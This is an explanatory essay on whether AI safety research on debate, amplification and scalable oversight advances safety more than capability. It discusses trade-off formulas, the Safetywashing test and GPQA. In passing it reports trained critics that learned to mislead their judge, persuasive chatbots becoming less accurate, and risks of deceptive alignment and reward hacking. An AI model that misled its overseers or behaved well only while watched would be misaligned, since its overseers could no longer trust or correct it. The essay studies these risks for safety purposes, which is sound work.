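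The most persuasive political chatbots made many factual claims in their answers, and this accounted for about half of the explainable differences in persuasiveness. The debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained also won by presenting more evidence, but a program verified its quotations and the judge also saw the opponent's evidence. The chatbots had no opponent, and their claims became less accurate as the chatbots became more persuasive.

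The political study shows that training can make models considerably better at persuading real people, and that it can also make them less accurate if it includes nothing to maintain accuracy. But the study doesn't show how much debate training would affect persuasion, because debate training doesn't reward a model for changing people's political opinions.

### Whether an opponent is enough

Defenders of debate reply that ordinary training already rewards persuasion. Elasky and colleagues compare this training to paying an expert based on how good the work looks to a non-expert, which gives the expert a reason to be as persuasive as possible. When asked at his 2024 talk whether rewarding good debaters would also make models manipulative, Michael called this a common worry and answered that debate has to rely on the opponent to point out lies and manipulation. He added that the judge could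 accept arguments only from debaters who follow rules of good faith, with the opponent helping to enforce them.

The reply is right that debate should be compared with what developers would otherwise do. For tasks that no program can check, that usually means training on approval without an opponent. Consultancy is a simplified version of this, and in the experiments with hidden stories, making consultants more persuasive either lowered the judge's accuracy or left it unchanged, while debate did better. The reply is weaker where developers can use RLVR, but there they have little reason to use debate.

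How well an opponent restrains persuasion depends on the rules and the evidence. Debate worked well when the judge could rely on verified quotations. Similarly, in the detective study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic was meant to keep the proposer honest, but nobody could answer the critic's final statement, and the critic learned to mislead the judge.

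Even training against a good opponent protects users only if the model learns a lasting habit of honesty. The model might instead learn that false claims fail when an opponent is present, and behave differently without one. The published experiments do not distinguish these two outcomes.

Debate research probably gives little help to someone building a propaganda model, because training a model directly to persuade people is simpler and requires no opponent. The risk is greater with models meant to be helpful. A model trained through debate to review dam reports could become better at defending all its reviews, including the wrong ones. To detect this, developers would have to test separately how often the model is right and how often it convinces people when it is wrong.

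## How to judge whether the research helps safety more than capability

Research on debate or amplification may raise capability and still be worth doing. To show that it does more harm than good, a critic has to estimate how much it adds to both safety and capability, and how much of each gain other people would have produced anyway.

### A simple test

Suppose a project brings safety forward by s months and dangerous capability forward by c months. Without the project, other people would have achieved a share r_s of the safety gain and a share r_c of the capability gain. The project's net benefit in months is

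s(1 − r_s) − c(1 − r_c)

Take an imaginary project that turns debate into a workable reward for open-ended research tasks, with s = 3 and c = 2. The result depends on what everyone else was doing:

| Situation | r_s | r_c | Safety added | Capability added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies were close to a similar reward, but few people were studying how judges fail | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | +1.1 |
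| Other oversight methods would have given most of the safety, but no company could train on such tasks | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.0 |

If companies were already close, the project is worth doing as long as s is more than 0.4 times c. If they weren't, s has to be more than four times c.

Risky work doesn't have a positive net benefit just because somebody else would do it anyway, though researchers often defend it that way. If r_s and r_c both equal r, the formula becomes (s − c)(1 − r), so a harmful project that others would have done 90% of anyway still does a tenth of the harm. The defence works only if others would have supplied a larger share of the capability than of the safety.

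It is hard to argue that debate helps safety more than capability when it is used as a training signal, because both gains come from the same improvement in the reward. A company that copied the method to improve performance would also get some of the oversight benefit. The safety and capability gains are more likely to differ for work that a company interested only in performance would skip, such as finding out when a judge stops being reliable.

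A month of safety may also be worth more or less than a month of capability. Christiano has suggested multiplying the acceleration by a trade-off rate, X, before subtracting it from the safety gain. He would rather have ten units of safety with one unit of capability than one unit of safety with none, which makes sense if X is below 9. He complained that people who worry about capability externalities rarely offer such estimates.

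He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%, or under four days a year. At that rate, they would need more than sixteen years to bring capability forward by two months. But a few projects could have large effects even if the average is low. Critics point to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI's alignment researchers helped train to follow instructions. They argue that it brought ChatGPT forward, which drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano puts more blame on OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to the public, since Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier and used it for research without publicity.

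### Time, adoption and motivated reasoning

The formula treats all months of safety research as interchangeable. *A note about differential technological development* uses a toy model to reject the idea that research is good on balance whenever it advances alignment more than capability. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on all the pieces at once. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

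Suppose some problems take 25 years to solve and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is 26 years away. That is just enough time. If a project completes all 900 years of divisible work but brings AGI forward by two years, it does enormous good by the simple formula. It still causes failure, because only 24 years remain for the problems that take 25.

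On this model, research that observes the behaviour of current systems is easy to divide among researchers, while research that needs new theory is not. Most experiments on debate training can therefore be divided. Designing a form of debate that handles obfuscated arguments is closer to theoretical work, which is slow and has to be done in sequence.

A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* applied the same reasoning to capability. If AGI also depends on a sequence of slow problems, safety researchers barely bring it closer when they advance only the capability work that can be split among many people. The commenter guessed, however, that the note's author would expect few slow problems to remain before AGI. In that case, every contribution brings AGI closer, but each is small compared with the work of a very large industry.

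Another commenter asked about scalable oversight, which some researchers see as the main route to safety and which takes time away from those pursuing other routes. A researcher who expects alignment to come from a new theory of minds could therefore give debate a negative score, while one who expects AI systems to help with alignment gives it a positive score, even if they agree about c.

Estimates of s are also easy to bias. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observed that most of the ways a project could advance alignment lie in the future, so people can reach any conclusion they like and will tend to conclude that their own work is good.

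The formula also leaves out who adopts the method. A developer can take the part that improves performance and drop the part that provides oversight, as Deep Cogito did with iterated amplification. Suppose the capability gain in the favourable case above is certain, but developers have only a 25% chance of keeping the oversight. The expected safety gain then falls from 1.5 months to 0.375. The capability gain is still 0.4 months, so the net benefit is slightly negative.

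### Whether AI should do work that people cannot judge

The value of s depends partly on which tasks AI systems should do at all. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, the AI researcher David Krueger discusses a common example in this field, an AI system that runs a company as its chief executive. He thinks that nobody should aim to build one, and that developers should instead make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge, unaided or with conventional tools, and agree not to go further. On this view, scalable oversight is mostly capabilities research, because a method for supervising an AI chief executive mainly makes it possible to have one.

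That conclusion applies to both debate and amplification. *My use of the phrase "Super-human feedback"* groups them with recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate a model's work. All three aim to give a model better feedback than one unaided person could. A team of people can also do this, so ten engineers who grade reviews of the dam report would be giving super-human feedback without AI help. Krueger objects to relying on AI to judge work that people can't.

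He does see a use for AI-assisted judgement on tasks that people can already judge. A developer could have both unaided and AI-assisted people check a system, and release it only if both groups consider it safe. Suppose the unaided group misses 10% of unsafe systems and the assisted group misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.5% of unsafe systems pass both checks. More safe systems also fail, however. If each group wrongly rejects 10% of them, the two together reject 19%. This use scores well on the net-benefit test because it adds a safeguard without extending AI to new work. But the mistakes won't be independent if the assistants mislead both groups.

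Krueger later added that he worries less about the effect on capability than about a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A system is supposed to be trustworthy because a safe assistant helped supervise it, but nobody has yet shown how to build that assistant. This is like a proof by induction whose base case is unproven.

The 2018 version of iterated amplification avoids circularity in theory, because the person does all the work in the first round and needs no trusted assistant. In practice, developers start from a language model that has already learned a great deal, and they can't assume that it is safe. Debate addresses the problem differently, since neither debater has to be trustworthy if each has a reason to expose the other. But the critics that learned to attack correct solutions show that the game doesn't always provide such a reason. If Krueger is right about circularity, the problem with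 scalable oversight is a low s more than a high c.

Christiano replies to Krueger that larger models are the main danger. In his view, an AI system clever enough to run a company is dangerous whether or not anyone gives it the job. If developers keep training more capable models but can only fine-tune them on tasks with an outside measure of success, the models will get better at predicting and manipulating whatever people measure. Christiano thinks this is likely to lead to catastrophic reward hacking or to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals.

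He argues that even a large model that nobody has trained to act would be dangerous, since anyone could fine-tune it. He would rather have a norm against building such large models. Making a model of a given size more useful could plausibly reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, because people could get the same work from a less capable model.

Krueger replied that the two norms, to stop building larger models and to keep AI off complicated tasks, don't conflict. Success with either depends largely on how seriously people take the danger and how well they coordinate. He also thought the training method mattered a lot, because without reinforcement learning or similar methods, developers might not get agents for a long time. Another commenter objected that a simple program could turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying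 it out. Krueger said he would count building such a program among the things to avoid.

Developers have since done what Christiano and Krueger both warned against by building larger models, training them with RLVR on tasks with an outside measure of success, and turning them into agents. This strengthens Christiano's case for scalable oversight, because refusing to do the research no longer keeps AI systems away from complicated work. It doesn't refute Krueger's view of what people should aim for, and a norm against using AI for work people can't judge might still be possible in particular areas, such as approving dams.

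### Whether capability researchers will do it anyway

Krueger acknowledged that scalable oversight research might be justified on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway, but said people should treat that argument with extreme caution. It can stop being true at a tipping point, where one person's refusal strongly affects what others consider acceptable, and these tipping points come at different times for different kinds of research. Conjecture similarly argues that anyone who thinks AGI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should regard speeding up public progress towards it as obviously bad, and should make exceptions only in extreme circumstances and on strong evidence.

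Another commenter replying to Krueger started from the same premise, that others will do the work, and concluded that safety researchers should leave it alone. The commenter argued that as models become more competent, AI companies will have strong incentives to find ways of training them beyond human level. They saw no reason for safety researchers to pursue this early, with high externalities, when other work was more clearly safe, and complained that most alignment teams with large amounts of computing power were already working on it. They made an exception for supervision of specific human values, such as judgements about wellbeing.

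If this reply is right, r_s and r_c in the formula are both large, so the project has little effect on the world in either direction, and its main downside is that the researchers could have done something else. The history of these techniques partly supports the reply. People working on board games devised expert iteration, and other researchers published an adversarial critic for open-ended writing nine months before the Gemini debate results.

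But companies don't necessarily build the same version. Those that borrowed or reinvented amplification left out the overseer, and a company that cares only about performance has little reason to keep a weak but trusted judge. Safety researchers can therefore lower r_s by working on the parts that others would leave out.

Another commenter doubted that Krueger's preferred research would avoid the problem. Krueger wanted methods that learn more from each human judgement, because he expected human labour to run short, but such methods would help capability too. The commenter saw some advance in capability as an acceptable downside of doing the work, since research that avoids it tends to have little connection with machine learning. Krueger largely agreed, but thought researchers should try to do less ambitious things properly before asking how to do the most ambitious things as safely as possible.

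### Whether better debate hides deeper problems

A method can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Joe Collman raised this objection with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who works on debate (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). Collman expects debate research to produce something that appears to work to many people but fails catastrophically, before it produces something that does work. Debate may remove some kinds of failure, but confidence in it could lead developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

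For example, suppose each release of a powerful system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Debate reduces this to 3%, but the developer believes it is now only 1% and makes two releases instead of one. The total risk rises from 4% to 5.9% (1 − 0.97² ≈ 0.059), because the extra release adds more risk than debate removes.

Shah answered that the argument would count against nearly all safety work. In other fields, he said, engineers mostly ignored this effect, known as risk compensation, and still made things safer. He doubted that the people who put seat belts in cars spent long on whether drivers would take more risks. Collman agreed about other fields but argued that AI is different. People can build AI systems without understanding them, one failure may be impossible to recover from, and each new generation can behave in ways that earlier ones did not suggest. A car maker who is too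 confident can learn from accident figures, but an AI developer might not find out until it is too late.

Shah replied that none of this showed the effect would be large. If developers become bolder when they perceive less risk, stopping all work on building safe AI should make them more cautious, but he thought it would hardly slow the race for capability.

He also separated risk compensation from the worry that adopting weak safety measures uses up the will to adopt strong ones. How serious that worry is depends on how much people would give up for safety, how much time is left and how feasible the stronger measures are. He was pessimistic about feasibility, and put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research at under 5%, perhaps under 1%. Collman wanted to also consider how much safety the weak and strong measures would each provide, because he thought Shah overestimated what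 debate could do.

Collman and Shah disagreed mainly about whether technical work can reduce the danger much without international coordination. Collman thought a catastrophe was very likely without coordination. Shah agreed that, if so, a lot of technical work, including debate, would look harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate, but he rejected the assumption. They could therefore agree on every debate experiment and still disagree about whether s is positive or negative.

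Some of the dispute can be tested. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, thought debate would probably be adequate against models that were slightly cleverer than people and secretly working against their developers, if rare failures weren't disastrous and the models tried a wide enough range of behaviour during training. He suggested checking this by training models to sabotage research and seeing whether the safeguards caught them. Collman wanted researchers to work harder to find the most important ways debate could fail.

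The results on critics that bluff, and on judges whose reliability falls while the reward rises, give developers a reason to be less confident in debate. Collman's objection therefore applies less to these results than to a paper that only reports a higher score.

### Speeding up the skills that safety research needs

Some safety researchers want to advance certain capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for bringing forward the point at which AI systems can take over safety research, relative to when they gain more dangerous abilities. Such systems would have to be broadly aligned and good at both messy conceptual work and AI research and development. Greenblatt and Stastny think handing over the research to less capable models would be safer, so they want to improve the necessary skills without raising general ability too much.

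Wei Dai has suggested making AI systems better at strategy, so that they might recognise that continued AI self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warns that better strategy could help unaligned systems take over. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a project to measure and improve conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions, such as those in philosophy, whose true answers nobody can look up.

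The main objection is that safety research and AI development have many of the same bottlenecks. Current models are unreliable at tasks without a known answer and bad at judging confused evidence, which holds them back in both. A skill may also help with more tasks than its developers intended. The instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a minor way to get more careful answers, worked on many kinds of problem and helped to inspire reasoning models.

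Faster progress particularly hurts people whose work mainly needs time, such as those negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power. If AI systems are already good enough at alignment research but people can't trust them to do it honestly, making them better at it doesn't solve the problem. Lack of trust seems the more likely obstacle, because research skill tends to improve as models grow anyway, while problems such as flattery and dishonesty persist.

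If rapid progress on conceptual reasoning is possible, and the skill overlaps with those useful for AI development, then companies probably haven't found all the easy gains in capability. This weakens the defense that companies already spend so much on capability that a small safety project won't add anything. A narrower skill such as philosophy might overlap less with AI development, though it is unclear whether a model can become good at philosophy without improving at conceptual work in general. Clear examples of language models improving at one such skill alone would considerably weaken the objection that this research advances capability.

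Debate addresses this shared bottleneck directly, since its purpose is to supply a reward where there is no known answer. A version that worked on alignment proposals would probably also work on plans for training larger models. This raises c for the tasks where debate would help safety most. Amplification has the same problem if people can split up research questions well, because the method for splitting them need not depend on what the research is for.

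Unlike a general improvement in reasoning, debate and amplification are also meant to help people decide whether to trust the answers. That makes them better candidates for deliberate acceleration, as long as the overseers stay reliable.

### Measuring safety and capability separately

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure how a method affects both general ability and safety. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* recommended their argument for minimizing capability externalities as a complement to the post's argument about time.

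Hendrycks illustrated the approach with adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Training an image model to resist such inputs improves its robustness score but lowers its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition that tracks performance on many other tasks. He argued that if robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capability researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should work on something else.

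He also breaks truthfulness into parts. Accuracy means having correct beliefs, which is a capability. Calibration means expressing the right amount of confidence, and honesty means reporting what the model internally represents as true. He counts the last two as safety goals.

Hendrycks, who signs his forum comments "Dan H", asks safety researchers for the same kind of evidence. He said he had seen no empirical demonstration that one programme of adversarial training could advance safety more than capability. Christiano objects that solving problems people actually have will nearly always make AI more valuable. Even robustness and honesty have commercial effects, because unreliable models and confident falsehoods are major obstacles to selling AI. Hendrycks answers that a product can become more valuable without becoming more intelligent, and that he is concerned with intelligence.

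By this standard, debate training has mixed results. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge stayed reliable for longer, which counts as a safety gain, and peak accuracy was higher, which counts as a capability gain, though not when compared with RLVR. Applying the advice properly would also mean testing the trained models on unrelated tasks, such as coding or biology. If judges became more reliable while scores on those tasks stayed level, the research would clearly help safety more than capability.

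The 2018 amplification experiments are harder to judge. They showed no capability gain over training on correct answers, but they also had no separate measure of safety, because answers to the puzzles were either right or wrong and the models had no opportunity to mislead anyone. A new experiment would measure safety separately if some copies of the model deliberately gave false subanswers and the overseer had to notice them.

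Research on weak-to-strong generalization has the same difficulty. It studies how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people someday supervising models smarter than they are. Researchers measure success by how well the strong model performs, which led one commenter on *Weak-to-strong generalization* to ask how this was alignment work when it seemed to measure only capabilities.

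### The *Safetywashing* test

*Safetywashing* gives a way to check safety benchmarks themselves. It combines each model's results on standard capability benchmarks into one general capability score, then calculates, across many models, how strongly that score correlates with the score on a safety benchmark. If the two rise together, the safety benchmark mostly measures general capability.

The usual measure is a rank correlation. Suppose there are five models, ranked from the most capable to the least:

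| Model | Capability | Answering science questions | Admitting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

With n models, and d the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For the science questions, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, so the ranking adds almost no information to the capability score. For admitting mistakes, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3, so this test measures something other than capability. That doesn't prove the test is important for safety, since a test of how often models use semicolons might also have a low correlation.

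Most results on debate and amplification would fail this test if researchers reported only the final model's accuracy. The judge's accuracy is not much more informative, because more capable judges get more verdicts right with or without a debate. A better measure is how much more accurate the same judge is after hearing a debate than after hearing only one side. For amplification, researchers could compare how many errors the same overseer finds in a set of faulty answers with and without the record of subquestions.

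A method's value depends on how it changes the results for a given model, which a correlation across models doesn't measure. A high correlation therefore isn't evidence that the method is useless. Debate could make a judge much more reliable at every level of capability even if more capable models always scored higher.

### GPQA

The questions in GPQA can serve both safety and capability research. David Rein, Julian Michael and colleagues, several of whom also worked on debate, published the 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. Experts in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would have given 25%.

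Rein and colleagues wanted this gap between the two groups because researchers on scalable oversight need questions that have known answers but that a judge can't answer alone. Such questions let researchers test whether a debate or an AI assistant leads the judge to the truth. The best model tested, based on GPT-4, scored 39%, but Rein and colleagues expected later models to know more than the judges.

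AI companies soon adopted GPQA as a standard test of scientific reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it reported that o1 had outperformed human experts on a subset called GPQA Diamond. Leading models now score above 90% on that subset. Companies use these scores to advertise capability, with no judge or debate involved.

Those scores don't measure progress in oversight, but the questions still suit oversight experiments. Suppose a model answers 90% of them correctly, a non-expert judge answers 34% alone, and the judge reaches 60% after reading a debate. Debate has then closed 46% of the gap between the judge and the model (26 of 56 points). If a later model scores 95% and the judge still reaches only 60%, the share falls to 43%, which means oversight has fallen further behind capability.

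GPQA probably contributed somewhat to capability, because developers improve what they can measure. But companies badly needed harder questions once their models had mastered the older tests, and others would have written them, so r_c was high. Without oversight researchers, a set of questions chosen because skilled non-experts fail them even with web access was less likely to appear. GPQA resembles the favourable case in the net-benefit formula if researchers use it to find out when debate misleads a judge. If it serves only to rank new models, s is close to zero and GPQA's main effect is its small contribution to capability.
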